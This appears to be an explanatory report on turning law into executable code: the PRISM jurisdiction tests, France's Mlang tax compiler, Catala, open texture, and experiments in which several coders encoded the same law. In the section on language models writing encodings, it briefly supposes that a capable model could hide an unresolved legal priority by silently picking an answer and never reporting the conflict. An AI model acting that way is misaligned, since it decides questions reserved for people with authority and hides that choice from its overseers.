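Ma and colleagues tested PRISM on 30 cases that an expert in European civil procedure had written and validated. They compared it with the same model alone and with the same model plus retrieval, which put relevant provisions in the prompt but imposed no schema or checks.

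| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal correctness | 20.0% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Citation precision | 25.0% | 42.8% | 77.8% |
| Priority accuracy | 36.7% | 56.7% | 93.3% |
| Abstention quality | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Schema compliance | not given | not given | 100% |
| Rule satisfaction | not given | not given | 100% |

An answer counted as legally correct if its conclusion and its type of jurisdiction both matched the expert's. PRISM was correct in 14 of 30 cases, compared with 9 for the model with retrieval and 6 for the model alone. All of PRISM's answers satisfied every encoded rule, including the 16 that were wrong. Its five-case lead over retrieval could easily be chance in a test of this size.

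PRISM's largest gains were on measures that are weaker indicators of whether the answer was right. Citation precision is the share of cited provisions that also appear in the expert's answer, so leaving out an essential provision does not lower it. Priority accuracy tests whether the chosen type matches the cited provision that ranks highest in PRISM's own order of priority. The mistaken vineyard decision would get full marks for priority accuracy because it never cites Article 24. PRISM did no better than retrieval on abstention, which measures whether the system withheld a conclusion when necessary facts were missing.

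### Where the priority order departs from the law

The order correctly puts Article 24 first, but its treatment of appearance is wrong. The EU's highest court settled that point more than forty years ago. According to Quimbee's summary of *Elefanten Schuh GmbH v. Jacqmain*, a German company hired a Belgian resident, Pierre Jacqmain, under a contract that named the courts of Kleve in Germany. He sued in Belgium after losing his job. The company responded to the claim but did not challenge the Belgian court's jurisdiction until nine months later.

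The European Court of Justice held in *Elefanten Schuh GmbH v Pierre Jacqmain* (1981) that the rule on appearance applies even where the parties have agreed on another court. A defendant can contest jurisdiction and argue the merits at the same time, but an objection comes too late if it follows what national law treats as the first defence. The court was interpreting Article 18 of the 1968 Brussels Convention. The current Regulation keeps the rule in Article 26, which makes an exception for exclusive jurisdiction under Article 24 but none for agreements. The priority that Article 31 gives to a chosen court is expressly subject to Article 26.

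Suppose the Munich company had sold the grower harvesting machines instead of leasing him land, again with a clause naming Munich. The company sues in Lyon, and he argues the merits there without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. The Lyon court has jurisdiction because he appeared, but PRISM's order ranks the agreement above the appearance and wrongly selects Munich. The mistake is easy to make because a chosen court's jurisdiction is normally "exclusive" too, but only exclusive jurisdiction under Article 24 overrides an appearance.

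The order also ranks Article 7 above Article 4, although the Regulation normally lets the claimant choose between them. If the company sued the grower in the grower's home city of Milan over a contract with no choice-of-court clause, the Milan court could not refuse the case on the ground that the place of performance was in France.

Article 31 does not belong in the list. It determines which courts must wait or withdraw when several have the same case, but it gives no court jurisdiction over a new dispute. Article 29, which the order omits, sets the general rule that the first court goes ahead. Article 31 largely reverses that rule when the parties have agreed on a court, so that the chosen court can go ahead even if a claimant sued first in another country.

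The order also omits the Regulation's special protections for consumers, employees and insured people. Jacqmain was an employee, and under the current rules a clause in his contract would bind him only in limited circumstances.

Most of these are errors of interpretation, and a programmer could correct them without resolving any open-textured terms. Protected groups aside, the program would first check whether Article 24 applies, then whether the defendant appeared without a timely objection, then whether a valid agreement exists. If none of these applied, it would let the claimant choose between Articles 4 and 7. Separate rules would handle parallel proceedings.

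Some of the conditions would still need human judgment. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Estasis Salotti Di Colzani Aimo Et Gianmario Colzani v Ruewa Polstereimaschinen Gmbh* that a court must examine whether the parties really consented to a clause, and that their consent must be "clearly and precisely demonstrated". That case concerned terms printed on the back of a contract. A program can require a "yes" in the field for consent, but someone has to read the contract to decide whether the parties consented.

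PRISM's perfect rule score therefore means that its answers agreed with the rules its designers had encoded. Where the priority order misstates the law, following it may require a legally wrong answer. It isn't clear from the published scores how many of the 16 errors arose this way and how many came from facts the model missed. The test cases covered the same categories as the priority order, so they may have included few disputes in which those categories conflict as they did in Jacqmain's.

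### What the mask and the repair each contributed

The PRISM test measured the whole process at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from constrained decoding and how much from repair. The latest version of the paper adds a legal test that partly separates the two. Two graduate students in private international law invented 60 cases and agreed on the answers before any model ran. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, answered each case three times under each of four conditions.

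An answer succeeded if the system released it, its structure was valid, it met the common output rules, and it matched the students' answer on four points: the conclusion, the main type of jurisdiction, at least one required provision, and whether the conclusion was conditional. The model alone succeeded 40.6 per cent of the time, and retrieval raised this to 53.3 per cent. Enforcing a strict schema brought it to 56.1 per cent, an increase that chance could explain. The schema was rarely needed, since 178 of 180 answers had a valid structure without it. Adding the checks, one repair attempt and the option to withhold an answer raised success to 79.4 per cent.

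Some of that last gain came from better labels on the same decision. In one case, two parties living in Italy had chosen the Swedish courts, and one of them sued in Italy. The conclusion in the model's draft was that the Italian court should decline jurisdiction in favour of the chosen court, but the main type of jurisdiction was given as "exclusive" when the encoding required "agreement". The repair swapped the two labels, and the answer then counted as a success, although its conclusion, court and cited provisions were unchanged. In all, repair made 40 of 62 answers match the students' and made 3 answers that had matched no longer match.

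The system released 176 answers in this last condition, and 33 of them still did not match. Answers that did match could also be legally unsound. In a case about a French consumer who had bought furniture from a Dutch trader, an answer from the retrieval condition passed the automatic scoring, but experts judged it unacceptable. It had inferred from the trader's home in the Netherlands that the courts of Amsterdam in particular had jurisdiction. Ma and colleagues also developed the retrieval system on the same 60 cases, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

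The PRISM version of the paper calls the legal experiment a feasibility test and describes the system as a way to narrow what people must review, with experts and regulators still responsible for approval. The evidence record supports this by letting a lawyer who reviews the vineyard decision see whether the model recorded the land and which provisions it considered. If she noticed that the priority order was wrong, a programmer could correct it once for every later case.

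It is still unknown whether this saves work, because none of the experiments in the latest version measured the hours people spent preparing the rules or reviewing the results. In the PRISM test, the rule score would not have helped a reviewer decide which answers to read, since the 16 wrong answers had the same perfect score as the 14 right ones.

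## Tax and benefit law written as programs

Ma and colleagues encoded the rules on jurisdiction for an experiment. France's tax administration, the DGFiP, has relied on an encoding of income tax law for more than thirty years. Taxpayers correct and submit an online form that the state has mostly filled in, and a program computes what the household owes. The bill is correct if the encoding follows the law and the form is accurate. No language model takes part, so the system needs neither a mask nor a repair loop.

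### A new compiler for French income tax

The French tax administration writes the tax rules in M, a programming language it designed for this purpose in 1990, and updates them every year. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how a compiler, which translates one programming language into another, turned about 90,000 lines of M into 535,000 lines of C, a general-purpose language. M could not express some of what the administration needed, such as running the whole calculation again without a category of tax credits. Nobody there had the expertise to extend M, so in 1995 staff began writing the missing logic directly in C, and this part grew to 35,000 lines. The administration kept this C code secret because it feared security flaws, so people outside could read most of the rules but could not reproduce their own tax bills.

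The new compiler, Mlang, reads the existing M rules, and a companion language called M++ replaces the secret C code. Before they could build it, Merigoux and colleagues spent over a year working out exactly what a rule in M means. They began by entering invented households into the public online simulator. Later the administration let them read the old compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away.

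Much of the difficulty came from boxes that taxpayers leave blank. M treats a blank as "undefined" rather than zero. Undefined plus 5 is 5, but undefined times 5 is undefined, and so is any comparison with an undefined value. In a simplified rule from the paper, a household with more than two children gets a tax break of 20 per cent of its tax or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, and every other household gets the minimum. If a childless taxpayer left the box for children blank, the test "more than two" would be undefined, and so would the tax break. The rule avoids this by testing "children + 0", because adding zero turns a blank into a zero. If a programmer deleted the "+ 0" because it looked redundant, everyone who had left the box blank would lose the tax break.

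M also rounds positive numbers unusually, by adding 0.50005 and dropping the fraction, so 10.49996 becomes 11 instead of 10. A new compiler has to reproduce such details exactly, or some tax bills will change by a euro for no legal reason.

The administration's lawyers write test cases by hand. Many describe situations that the current rules reject, but Merigoux and colleagues could use 476 of them, and Mlang gave the expected result on every one. Because these tests covered a limited variety of households, the researchers randomly altered existing cases to make 1,267 more, but these were too similar to the originals to exercise much new code. They had more success with a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly changes test inputs to reach untested parts of the code. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These reached calculations that the lawyers' cases had missed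 and exposed a few bugs in Mlang. The researchers had no tests for the special rules that apply when an audit later changes a household's tax.

*The Mlang compiler*, MLanguage's public page for the project, reports that by September 2022 Mlang passed all the administration's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021. The page also warns that passing the randomised tests shows only that Mlang reproduces the administration's computation. If officials misread a provision when they wrote it in M, Mlang will reproduce the mistake. The lawyers' cases are better evidence of legal correctness, as long as the lawyers worked out the expected tax from the law rather than copying it from the old program.

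Even a faithful copy of the old system lets taxpayers check their bills and members of parliament estimate what a reform would cost. Mlang can also remove instructions that a particular question doesn't need. For a household described only by its marital status and two salaries, it reduced 656,020 instructions to 553. Another government agency had already rewritten France's tax and benefit rules in Python, and several online simulators used that version. But it left out some unusual cases, and its results, unlike the DGFiP's, were not legally binding.

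Merigoux and colleagues reported that the administration had formally approved the replacement and expected Mlang to process every French tax return within a few years. There are signs that the tax administration has since taken over the project. OCamlPro, a French software company, lists work on Mlang for production among its activities. The owner of the original public repository archived it in January 2026, and the *Mlang* entry on data.code.gouv.fr, a catalogue of open-source code, now shows a repository under the tax administration's name. These sources do not establish how many tax bills, if any, Mlang has computed.

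### Statute and code on the same page

Mlang makes the old encoding easier to run and inspect, but it doesn't help anyone write the next one correctly. Merigoux and colleagues said the natural next step was a successor to M with good tools for translating the law. Two of them helped create Catala, a language of this kind. Its users copy a paragraph of the statute into a file and write the matching code beside it. A lawyer can then compare each paragraph with its translation, and when parliament amends a paragraph, the programmer can see which code to change.

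The French military's payroll, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements, shows what can happen when software isn't connected to the law it implements. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the state tried three times to modernise the software, but the contractors' work was completely disconnected from the military statutes, and the state eventually scrapped the system. Some military spouses received a paycheck of three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

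Keeping the code beside the text is hard because statutes and programs usually put rules and exceptions in opposite orders. A statute states the general rule first and adds exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, while a program typically tests the most specific cases first and applies the general rule to whatever remains. To write an ordinary program, someone has to gather the exceptions from across the statute and reorder them, so the code no longer lines up with the text.

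Catala avoids the rearrangement by using default logic, a form of reasoning in which a conclusion holds unless something blocks it. A rule written *a* : *b* / *c* means that if *a* is true and *b* is consistent with everything known, then *c* follows. For a general tax rate, *a* might be "the household has taxable income", *b* "no exception applies" and *c* "the rate is 20 per cent". Catala uses a version with priorities, so the programmer can declare which of two rules overrides the other.

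Consider an invented income tax with three articles:

1. The rate is 20 per cent.
2. For a household with three or more children, the rate is 15 per cent.
3. For a household with an income below €10,000, the rate is zero.

The programmer writes Article 1 as the general rule and Articles 2 and 3 as separate exceptions to it. For each household, the program first checks which exceptions apply. If none applies, it uses the general rule. If one applies, it uses that exception. If both apply and nobody has declared which prevails, it reports a conflict and gives no answer.

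| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €40,000 | 1 | none | 20%, so €8,000 |
| €40,000 | 4 | Article 2 | 15%, so €6,000 |
| €8,000 | 0 | Article 3 | 0%, so nothing |
| €8,000 | 4 | Articles 2 and 3 | conflict |

An ordinary program would return an answer for the last household too. The family would owe €1,200 if the program tested for children first, and nothing if it tested for income first. Either version would run normally, and the programmer might never notice that they had decided a legal question. Catala exposes the question, so someone with authority has to answer it. If the tax administration's lawyers decide that poor families should pay nothing regardless of size, the programmer declares Article 3 an exception to Article 2, and the family's rate becomes zero.

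The program can also fail to produce an answer. If Article 1 covered only residents, no article would cover a non-resident with one child and €40,000, and the program would stop because it had no rate to apply. Stopping is also better than guessing, but the administration still has to decide what to do with the return.

The conflict appears only when the program processes a household that triggers both exceptions, so test cases with no poor, large families would not reveal it. A solver could search for such households in advance by checking whether "three or more children" and "income below €10,000" can both be true, but it couldn't determine which article should prevail.

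### A real statute with exceptions to exceptions

Section 121 of the US tax code, which Merigoux and colleagues use as their main example, shows how quickly such exceptions accumulate. A person who sells a home at a profit pays no tax on the gain if they owned it and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. The next one raises the cap to $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither has lost the benefit under another paragraph. That paragraph denies the whole benefit to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

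If a couple who meet all these conditions sell their house for a $600,000 gain, they pay tax on $100,000 of it. If only one of them lived there long enough, the $500,000 cap doesn't apply. Instead, the statute adds the caps the spouses would have had if unmarried, treating each as having owned the house for as long as either did. The spouse who lived there long enough has a cap of $250,000 and the other has none, so they pay tax on $350,000.

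In effect, the statute applies its rule for single people to each spouse and adds the results. Catala lets programmers do the same by dividing a program into "scopes", blocks that they can run again with different facts. They write the calculation for one person once, then run it for each spouse. An unmarried widow or widower who sells within two years of the spouse's death still gets the $500,000 cap if the couple met the joint conditions immediately before the death, so the program has to reuse the couple's test with the facts as of that time.

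The program does not decide one of the conditions, which is whether the property was a person's principal residence. Its input lists the periods when the property was each person's principal residence, and the program adds up the time and applies the two-year test. For someone who divides the year between two houses, a taxpayer, an official or a judge must first decide which house was the principal one. If that decision is wrong, the program will calculate the wrong tax without reporting a conflict.

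Merigoux and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof that the core steps of Catala's compiler preserve a program's meaning. An agency can thus translate an encoding into the programming language its systems use with less risk of adding an error. Like the proof about GreatGramma's masks, this one doesn't cover errors in the input, so the compiler will preserve any wrong figure in the encoding.

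### Encoding French family and housing benefits

Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits when they applied Catala to them. This is a practical argument for encoding a law even where an agency already has working software. Someone who encodes a statute paragraph by paragraph has to deal with every condition in it, including rarely relevant ones that testers may not have thought of. When the new program and the official one disagree about a family, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to check the text to find out which. Agreement is less conclusive, because both programs may contain the same misreading.

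Merigoux (2023) points out in *Experience report* that most earlier encodings covered law that no agency had automated, so there was no official program to compare them with. For housing benefits, he and others tried to replicate a program in daily use, the national family benefits agency (CNAF)'s CRISTAL system, but they couldn't see its code. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes how the team rebuilt the calculation and met the ministry officials who write the housing rules.

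The team identified three kinds of small choices that developers make, without anyone noticing, when they translate the law into code: imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. Even where a program rounds can affect people's money. Suppose a formula gives a tenant €100.60 a month. If the program rounds each payment to the nearest euro, the tenant receives €1,212 over the year. If it rounds only the annual total, the tenant receives €1,207. When the law doesn't specify the method, a developer has to choose one, and the officials who wrote the rule may never hear of it.

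The investigation also found that nobody had an overview of the whole area of law, and that errors in published legal texts were routine. If a decree refers to the wrong paragraph, encoding it literally may produce an absurd benefit, but a programmer who silently corrects the reference changes the law without authority. Writing the code beside the decree doesn't resolve this, but it lets a lawyer see that the two differ and ask the ministry to correct the text.

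Agencies also split cases between software and staff, and the article found this division throughout the administration. This limits what an encoding can guarantee, because even a perfectly encoded benefit formula has no effect on a claim that an official calculates by hand.

French agencies have tried Catala, but the evidence does not show routine use. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) reports two completed proofs of concept, with CNAF and the tax administration. An agency can complete a proof of concept without using it to pay any benefits. The announcement describes what Catala "could eventually" do for administrative procedures and mentions no agency that uses it to decide real claims.

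### Whether language models can write the encoding

The amount of manual work is one obstacle to wider use. A person has to read each paragraph of the law, choose an interpretation and write the code, then repeat part of the work whenever the law changes. A language model could write a first draft for a lawyer and a programmer to correct.

A benchmark from 2025 tests models on translating law into code. It has 416 items for training, 86 for adjusting a method before the final test, and 89 for the test itself. Some models saw only a few worked examples in the prompt, while others had further training on the task. The results suggested that automating the translation is feasible, although the significance of that finding depends on how one grades the code.

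One way to score a model's code is to measure how closely it resembles code a person wrote for the same passage. In the invented tax above, suppose the model omits only the declaration that Article 3 prevails over Article 2. Its code would be nearly identical to the person's and score well, but it would give no answer for a poor family with four children. Another model might write a program that computes the right tax for everyone but scores badly because it uses different names and arranges the conditions differently.

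Another way to check the code is to compile it. This catches misspelt keywords and undeclared variables, but not a rate entered as 1.5 per cent instead of 15 per cent. The three wrong norms that GPT-4 produced in Wiles's small experiment also ran without errors.

Running the code on households with known results comes closer to measuring legal correctness. The choice of households matters, because only the fourth in the table above would reveal the missing priority. Ideally, lawyers would work out the known results from the statute. The DGFiP's hand-written cases would suit such a test, but MLanguage notes that the administration doesn't publish them. Mlang's developers released their randomised cases, but passing those would show only that a model can imitate the administration's program.

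In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University ran four experiments on food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, which US states administer under a mixture of federal and state rules. The experiments ranged from asking ordinary chatbots about the two programmes to having models turn policy into code. The chatbots gave mixed results and sometimes stated wrong information confidently. Models did better at extracting rules when they had the policy documents and a well-designed template to fill in, and better at writing code when the prompt was detailed and the policy simple. The researchers concluded that people must still review the output.

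Giving a model the right documents may not be enough if the documents disagree, as two chapters of Florida's policy manual did about the Medicaid income test. A model given both chapters might detect the discrepancy, which would be more useful to the state than a quick translation of either chapter into code.

Models have improved considerably since these experiments, so the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to current models. Better programming ability should mean fewer wrong figures, missing conditions and programs that fail to compile. But it doesn't give a model the authority to decide whether Article 2 or Article 3 prevails, and a capable model may hide that question by choosing a sensible answer and writing code that never reports a conflict. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring the model to declare a priority only when it can cite the words in the statute that establish it.

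## Open texture and experiments in encoding the same law

A model can cite the words that establish a priority only if the statute contains them. H.L.A. Hart, who posed the question of vehicles in a park, argued that no statute, however carefully drafted, settles every case. If he was right, better programmers and better models will not remove the difficulty, because in some cases the text doesn't contain an answer. Several experiments suggest how often encoders run into this problem, and how often they disagree for more ordinary reasons.

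### Core, penumbra and purpose

Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who in 1945 applied it to words for ordinary things. Waismann asked what people would call an animal that looked like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People haven't decided because they have never needed to. A longer definition of "cat" could cover both animals, but it would still leave out other unforeseen cases. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" has familiar doubtful cases, whereas speakers rarely hesitate over "cat" even though its definition is incomplete.

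Hart applied the idea to legal rules. A general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where its application is in doubt. In his example of a bylaw banning vehicles from a park, a car falls in the core and a toy car in the penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained that drafters cannot eliminate the penumbra because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully settled what they want. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet, without thinking of electric toy cars, has not chosen between quiet and the children's enjoyment. A programmer who encodes a toy car as a vehicle makes that choice for the council. The program could instead leave the decision to an official, as the British Nationality Act program did with good character.

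Citing Wittgenstein, Li (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Metis AI*: a norm cannot determine how it applies in a new case, and only a community's continuing practice does. Li concludes that the difficulty lies in the task and not in the limits of current models. If this holds for every norm, it applies to "30 days" as much as to "a reasonable time", since only a shared practice of counting fixes what 30 days are. But people count days almost uniformly and judge reasonableness very differently, so the argument gives no reason to think that fixed deadlines are hard to encode.

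Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, objected in 1958 that even Hart's clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary, but nobody can tell whether the bylaw forbids it without asking what the ban is for. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. A program that tested only whether someone was asleep would fine the first man and clear the second.

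Hart's account suggests that a program could handle cases in the core and an official those in the penumbra. If Fuller is right, the words alone don't show where the core ends, so the program can't reliably identify which cases to pass to the official. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer later replied that a rule can apply even where it defeats its own purpose, and that this is much of what makes it a rule. For example, a driver who exceeds the limit on an empty road at night is still speeding. Legal systems differ in how far they follow Fuller. Australian courts must consider a provision's context and purpose from the start, even when its words look clear, and may depart from the grammatical meaning as a result, according to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023).

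### Why legislators choose standards

Legislators often choose a standard even when they could write a rule, partly because of cost. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out their content in advance, and standards cost more to apply, because each dispute needs fresh judgment. So a rule makes sense for conduct that occurs millions of times a year, such as driving, and a standard makes sense for disputes that are rare and varied.

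Technology also changes faster than statutes. Witt and colleagues note that drafters may use vague language so that a law stays neutral between technologies and courts can apply it to new situations. Under the Australian Copyright Act 1968, for example, one test is whether a news report gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work it used. A requirement to print the author's name under the headline would have suited a newspaper in 1968 but couldn't sensibly be applied to a podcast. Vague language can also be chosen for less principled reasons. Legislators who can't agree on a number may agree on the word "reasonable", and Wiles observes that obscure wording can be used to advantage in legal matters.

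An encoder who replaces "sufficient acknowledgment" with a checklist is therefore undoing a decision that parliament may have made on purpose. A publisher can still use such a checklist for its own articles. Its software could block any article that quotes a work without the author's name, the title and a link, since including all three would probably satisfy the law in nearly every case. The software would also block some lawful articles, and the publisher would have to remember that its checklist is stricter than the law.

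### Precedents as a ranking of reasons

Courts answer many of the questions that a statute leaves open. The philosopher John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, argues that the law doesn't need a settled core of meaning at all. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains his account with Hart's park example. On this view, courts are bound by a ranking of reasons that earlier decisions have established.

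A court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle. The reason for the ban was that it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians (*D*). The reason against was that people ride it for recreation (*R*). By deciding as it did, the court ranked *D* above *R*. The ranking then governs later cases:

| New arrival | Reason to ban | Reason to admit | What the precedent requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
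| Motorised scooter | *D* | *R* | ban |
| Child's tricycle | none | *R* | admit |
| Ambulance | *D* | emergency use (*E*) | nothing, so the court may decide either way |

If the court admits the ambulance, it ranks *E* above *D*, and a later court must also admit a fire engine on its way to a fire. Each decision leaves less open. Software could keep track of much of this. Precedents are inconsistent if they rank one reason above another and also the reverse, and a solver can search for such pairs. If each side has ten factors and a reason can combine one or more of them, there are 1,023 possible reasons on each side and just over a million pairs to check.

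But someone has to decide whether the scooter presents reason *D*, and "speeds dangerous to pedestrians" is about as open to interpretation as "vehicle". People would disagree again about a scooter limited to 12 kilometres an hour. Later cases can also involve new reasons, such as a rider who cannot walk, and a court facing a new reason is not bound by the old ranking. Many decisions that agencies automate never reach a court, so there may be few precedents to rank.

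Higher courts can also overturn a ranking. Heydari and Leowald mention the case of a dredge, a floating machine for digging up the seabed. In 1992 a US appeals court held that a similar construction platform was not a vessel, and it later treated that precedent as settling the dredge's case. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel, so a program that followed the appeals court's precedent perfectly would have given the wrong answer.

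### Proving the computed part and checking the rest

Heydari and Leowald propose a system that leaves open texture in place and offers a weaker guarantee for arguments that need judgment than for computed results. A language model translates the law into a version of Catala, the language for statutes described above, extended to express obligations and permissions. A small separate program, which they call the kernel, then checks the translation. To test a property such as "the tax owed is never negative", the kernel uses a solver to check whether any possible input would break it. If none would, the property holds for every taxpayer. Otherwise, the solver returns an example that breaks it, and the model tries again.

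Their example of a computed result is a deadline in German civil law. A one-month period started by an event on 29 January 2027 would end on 29 February, which doesn't exist that year. The civil code moves the end back to 28 February, but that is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March. The kernel proves, among other things, that the deadline never falls before the event and that the weekend adjustment never makes it earlier. These are weak tests by themselves, because a program that mistakenly added a fortnight to every deadline would pass both. The kernel can also prove that the calculation follows from the encoded rules.

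When an argument needs judgment, the kernel checks only its structure. For example, the US Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states. Heydari and Leowald encode this as a five-factor test, and one factor is whether the activity is economic. The model must rate each factor as supporting regulation, opposing it or neutral, and give its reasons in words. The kernel rejects an analysis that skips a factor, takes the factors out of order or draws a conclusion that conflicts with the ratings. It doesn't check whether growing marijuana for one's own medical use is an economic activity, though a Supreme Court precedent now settles that question.

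Careful readers would value this because lawyers do leave out factors, but the structure is itself an interpretation. In the proposed encoding, a regulation of non-economic activity fails regardless of the remaining factors. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it need not adopt a categorical rule against counting the combined effects of non-economic activity. The kernel would therefore reject an argument that the Court had left open. A model can also address all five factors and be wrong about each.

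Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that an encoding may state the wrong rule, and that they haven't yet compared their design with existing legal AI. They suggest testing encodings against worked examples from legal commentaries and using the results as a training reward. They call this reward impossible to game, because the kernel never rewards anything it cannot certify. That is true of the proof, but the worked examples reflect the commentators' reading of the law, and the model would learn to reproduce that reading whether or not it is correct.

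### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Of all laws, a speed limit seems the most likely to be all core. The Practical Ethics blog at Oxford points out that speeding is a strict-liability offence, so the driver's knowledge and intentions don't matter, and a program needs only to compare the car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two co-authors tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which they presented at Stanford (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They gave 52 programmers the same record of a real car's speed during a drive, and each wrote a program to issue tickets for it.

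The programmers worked in three groups and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to enforce the letter of the law, and another its intent. The third worked from a written specification that had been through legal review. Although everyone had the same speeds and limits, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The specification reduced the differences but did not remove them.

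Programs that encode the same speed limit can issue very different numbers of tickets for the same drive. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second. A driver spends 90 seconds slightly above the limit, drops to the limit for one second, and then goes slightly above it for another 60. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 150 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch as an offence issues 2, one that ignores such a brief dip issues 1, and one that allows a small margin issues none. Slashdot's *Speeding Ticket Robots* (2013) quotes the researchers describing this choice between separate readings and continuous stretches.

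None of this involves a word like "reasonable". The speed limit left these matters out because they had always been handled by a police officer, who stops a driver once and may let a small excess pass. A legislature could settle them with a few more sentences. The same is true of at least some laws meant for machines. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) analyses a road-transport regulation intended for automatic enforcement, finds it ambiguous, and rewrites parts of it in logical form. Developers of self-driving cars face a harder version of the problem because their systems must obey the whole traffic code. The car's version of a traffic rule has to mean the same as the lawyer's, which Lukas Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022, *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*).

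### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The programmers in the speeding experiment had no legal training, which might explain part of the variation. Witt and colleagues therefore asked three legally trained research assistants to encode sections of the Australian Copyright Act. The three already worked together on a larger encoding project. Each worked alone for up to seven and a half hours a week over two weeks in late 2020, using only the statute and no case law.

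The coders used a language called Turnip, in which a coder first defines terms, usually statements that are true or false, and then combines them into if–then rules. Turnip has markers for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and lets one rule override another. In the first week the coders encoded four exceptions to infringement, covering research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Before the second week, they met online for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. They then encoded the sections on what copyright consists of, which works have it and what infringes it.

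The researchers compared two coders' files by dividing the number of items the files shared by the average number of items per file. They did this first with the files as submitted, then again after removing differences such as capitalization, tense and a stray "a" or "the".

| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
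| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise in shared terms is limited evidence of agreement, because people who work from a common list will naturally use the words on it. Shared rules are a better test, and only one pair of coders had any before tidying. Their score of 3.03 per cent, on files of 43 and 24 rules, amounts to one rule in common. The second week's sections may also have been easier. Witt and colleagues caution that the two weeks are not directly comparable and that three people are too few to generalise from.

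The figures also exaggerate how far the coders disagreed about the law. The comparison matches strings of text, so it counts "if A or B, then C" as different from the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they always give the same result. In the first week, tidying names and grammar alone raised the overlap in terms from about 4 to about 40 per cent. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) attributes the remaining differences to three likely causes: the difficulty of interpreting statutes, how finely each coder divided the text, and the different ways Turnip can express the same thing. Only the first clearly involves disagreement about the law.

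Some differences between the encodings would have legal consequences. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders marked these as obligations, but the third encoded them as plain facts, so that program would not detect an official ignoring one. In the published extracts, only one of the three encodings lists how much of the work was copied, though the other two coders may have put it in a separate rule. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately.

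The coders marked open-textured phrases, such as "the ordinary course of a business", for human interpretation. They could not have asked a court in advance what the phrases meant, because Australian courts may decide only disputes about an immediate right, duty or liability. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider change of view that fits these results. Encoders used to treat the work largely as literal translation, but researchers now question how useful that approach is.

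### Korean companies as an independent record

Coders who agree may still share a misreading. In November 2026, Bae released LexTemporis, a test bed for comparing encodings with what happened in practice (*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, 2026). Its main case is whether a South Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax, financing and procurement benefits. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023 and compared them with the results of a hand-written encoding.

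Broadly, a company qualifies if its average revenue over three years is below a ceiling for its industry, its assets are below 500 billion won and it is independent of larger groups. A company that outgrows these limits keeps its status for a three-year grace period. Korea introduced the revenue ceilings on 1 January 2015 to replace older tests based on employees and capital. Companies that qualified under the old tests could keep their status until 31 March 2018, under a transitional provision that appears at the end of the amending decree and is not mentioned in the main text of the statute.

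An encoding without the transitional provision matched between 83 and 86 per cent of the disclosures in each year from 2015 to 2017. Adding the provision raised the match to between 89 and 90 per cent. Over all nine years, it raised the match only from 87.8 to 88.9 per cent, because it had expired for most of them. For comparison, a program that called every company small or medium would be right about 66 per cent of the time. Applying the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years barely changed the agreement, so a programmer who checked every number in the main rules could still have missed the transitional provision, which had a larger effect.

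The final encoding matched 89.1 per cent of disclosures, and most of the mismatches seem to come from missing facts. Bae examined 60 of them. About 32 per cent pointed to the independence requirement, which the encoding omits, and 27 per cent to companies that had used up their grace period before the data begin.

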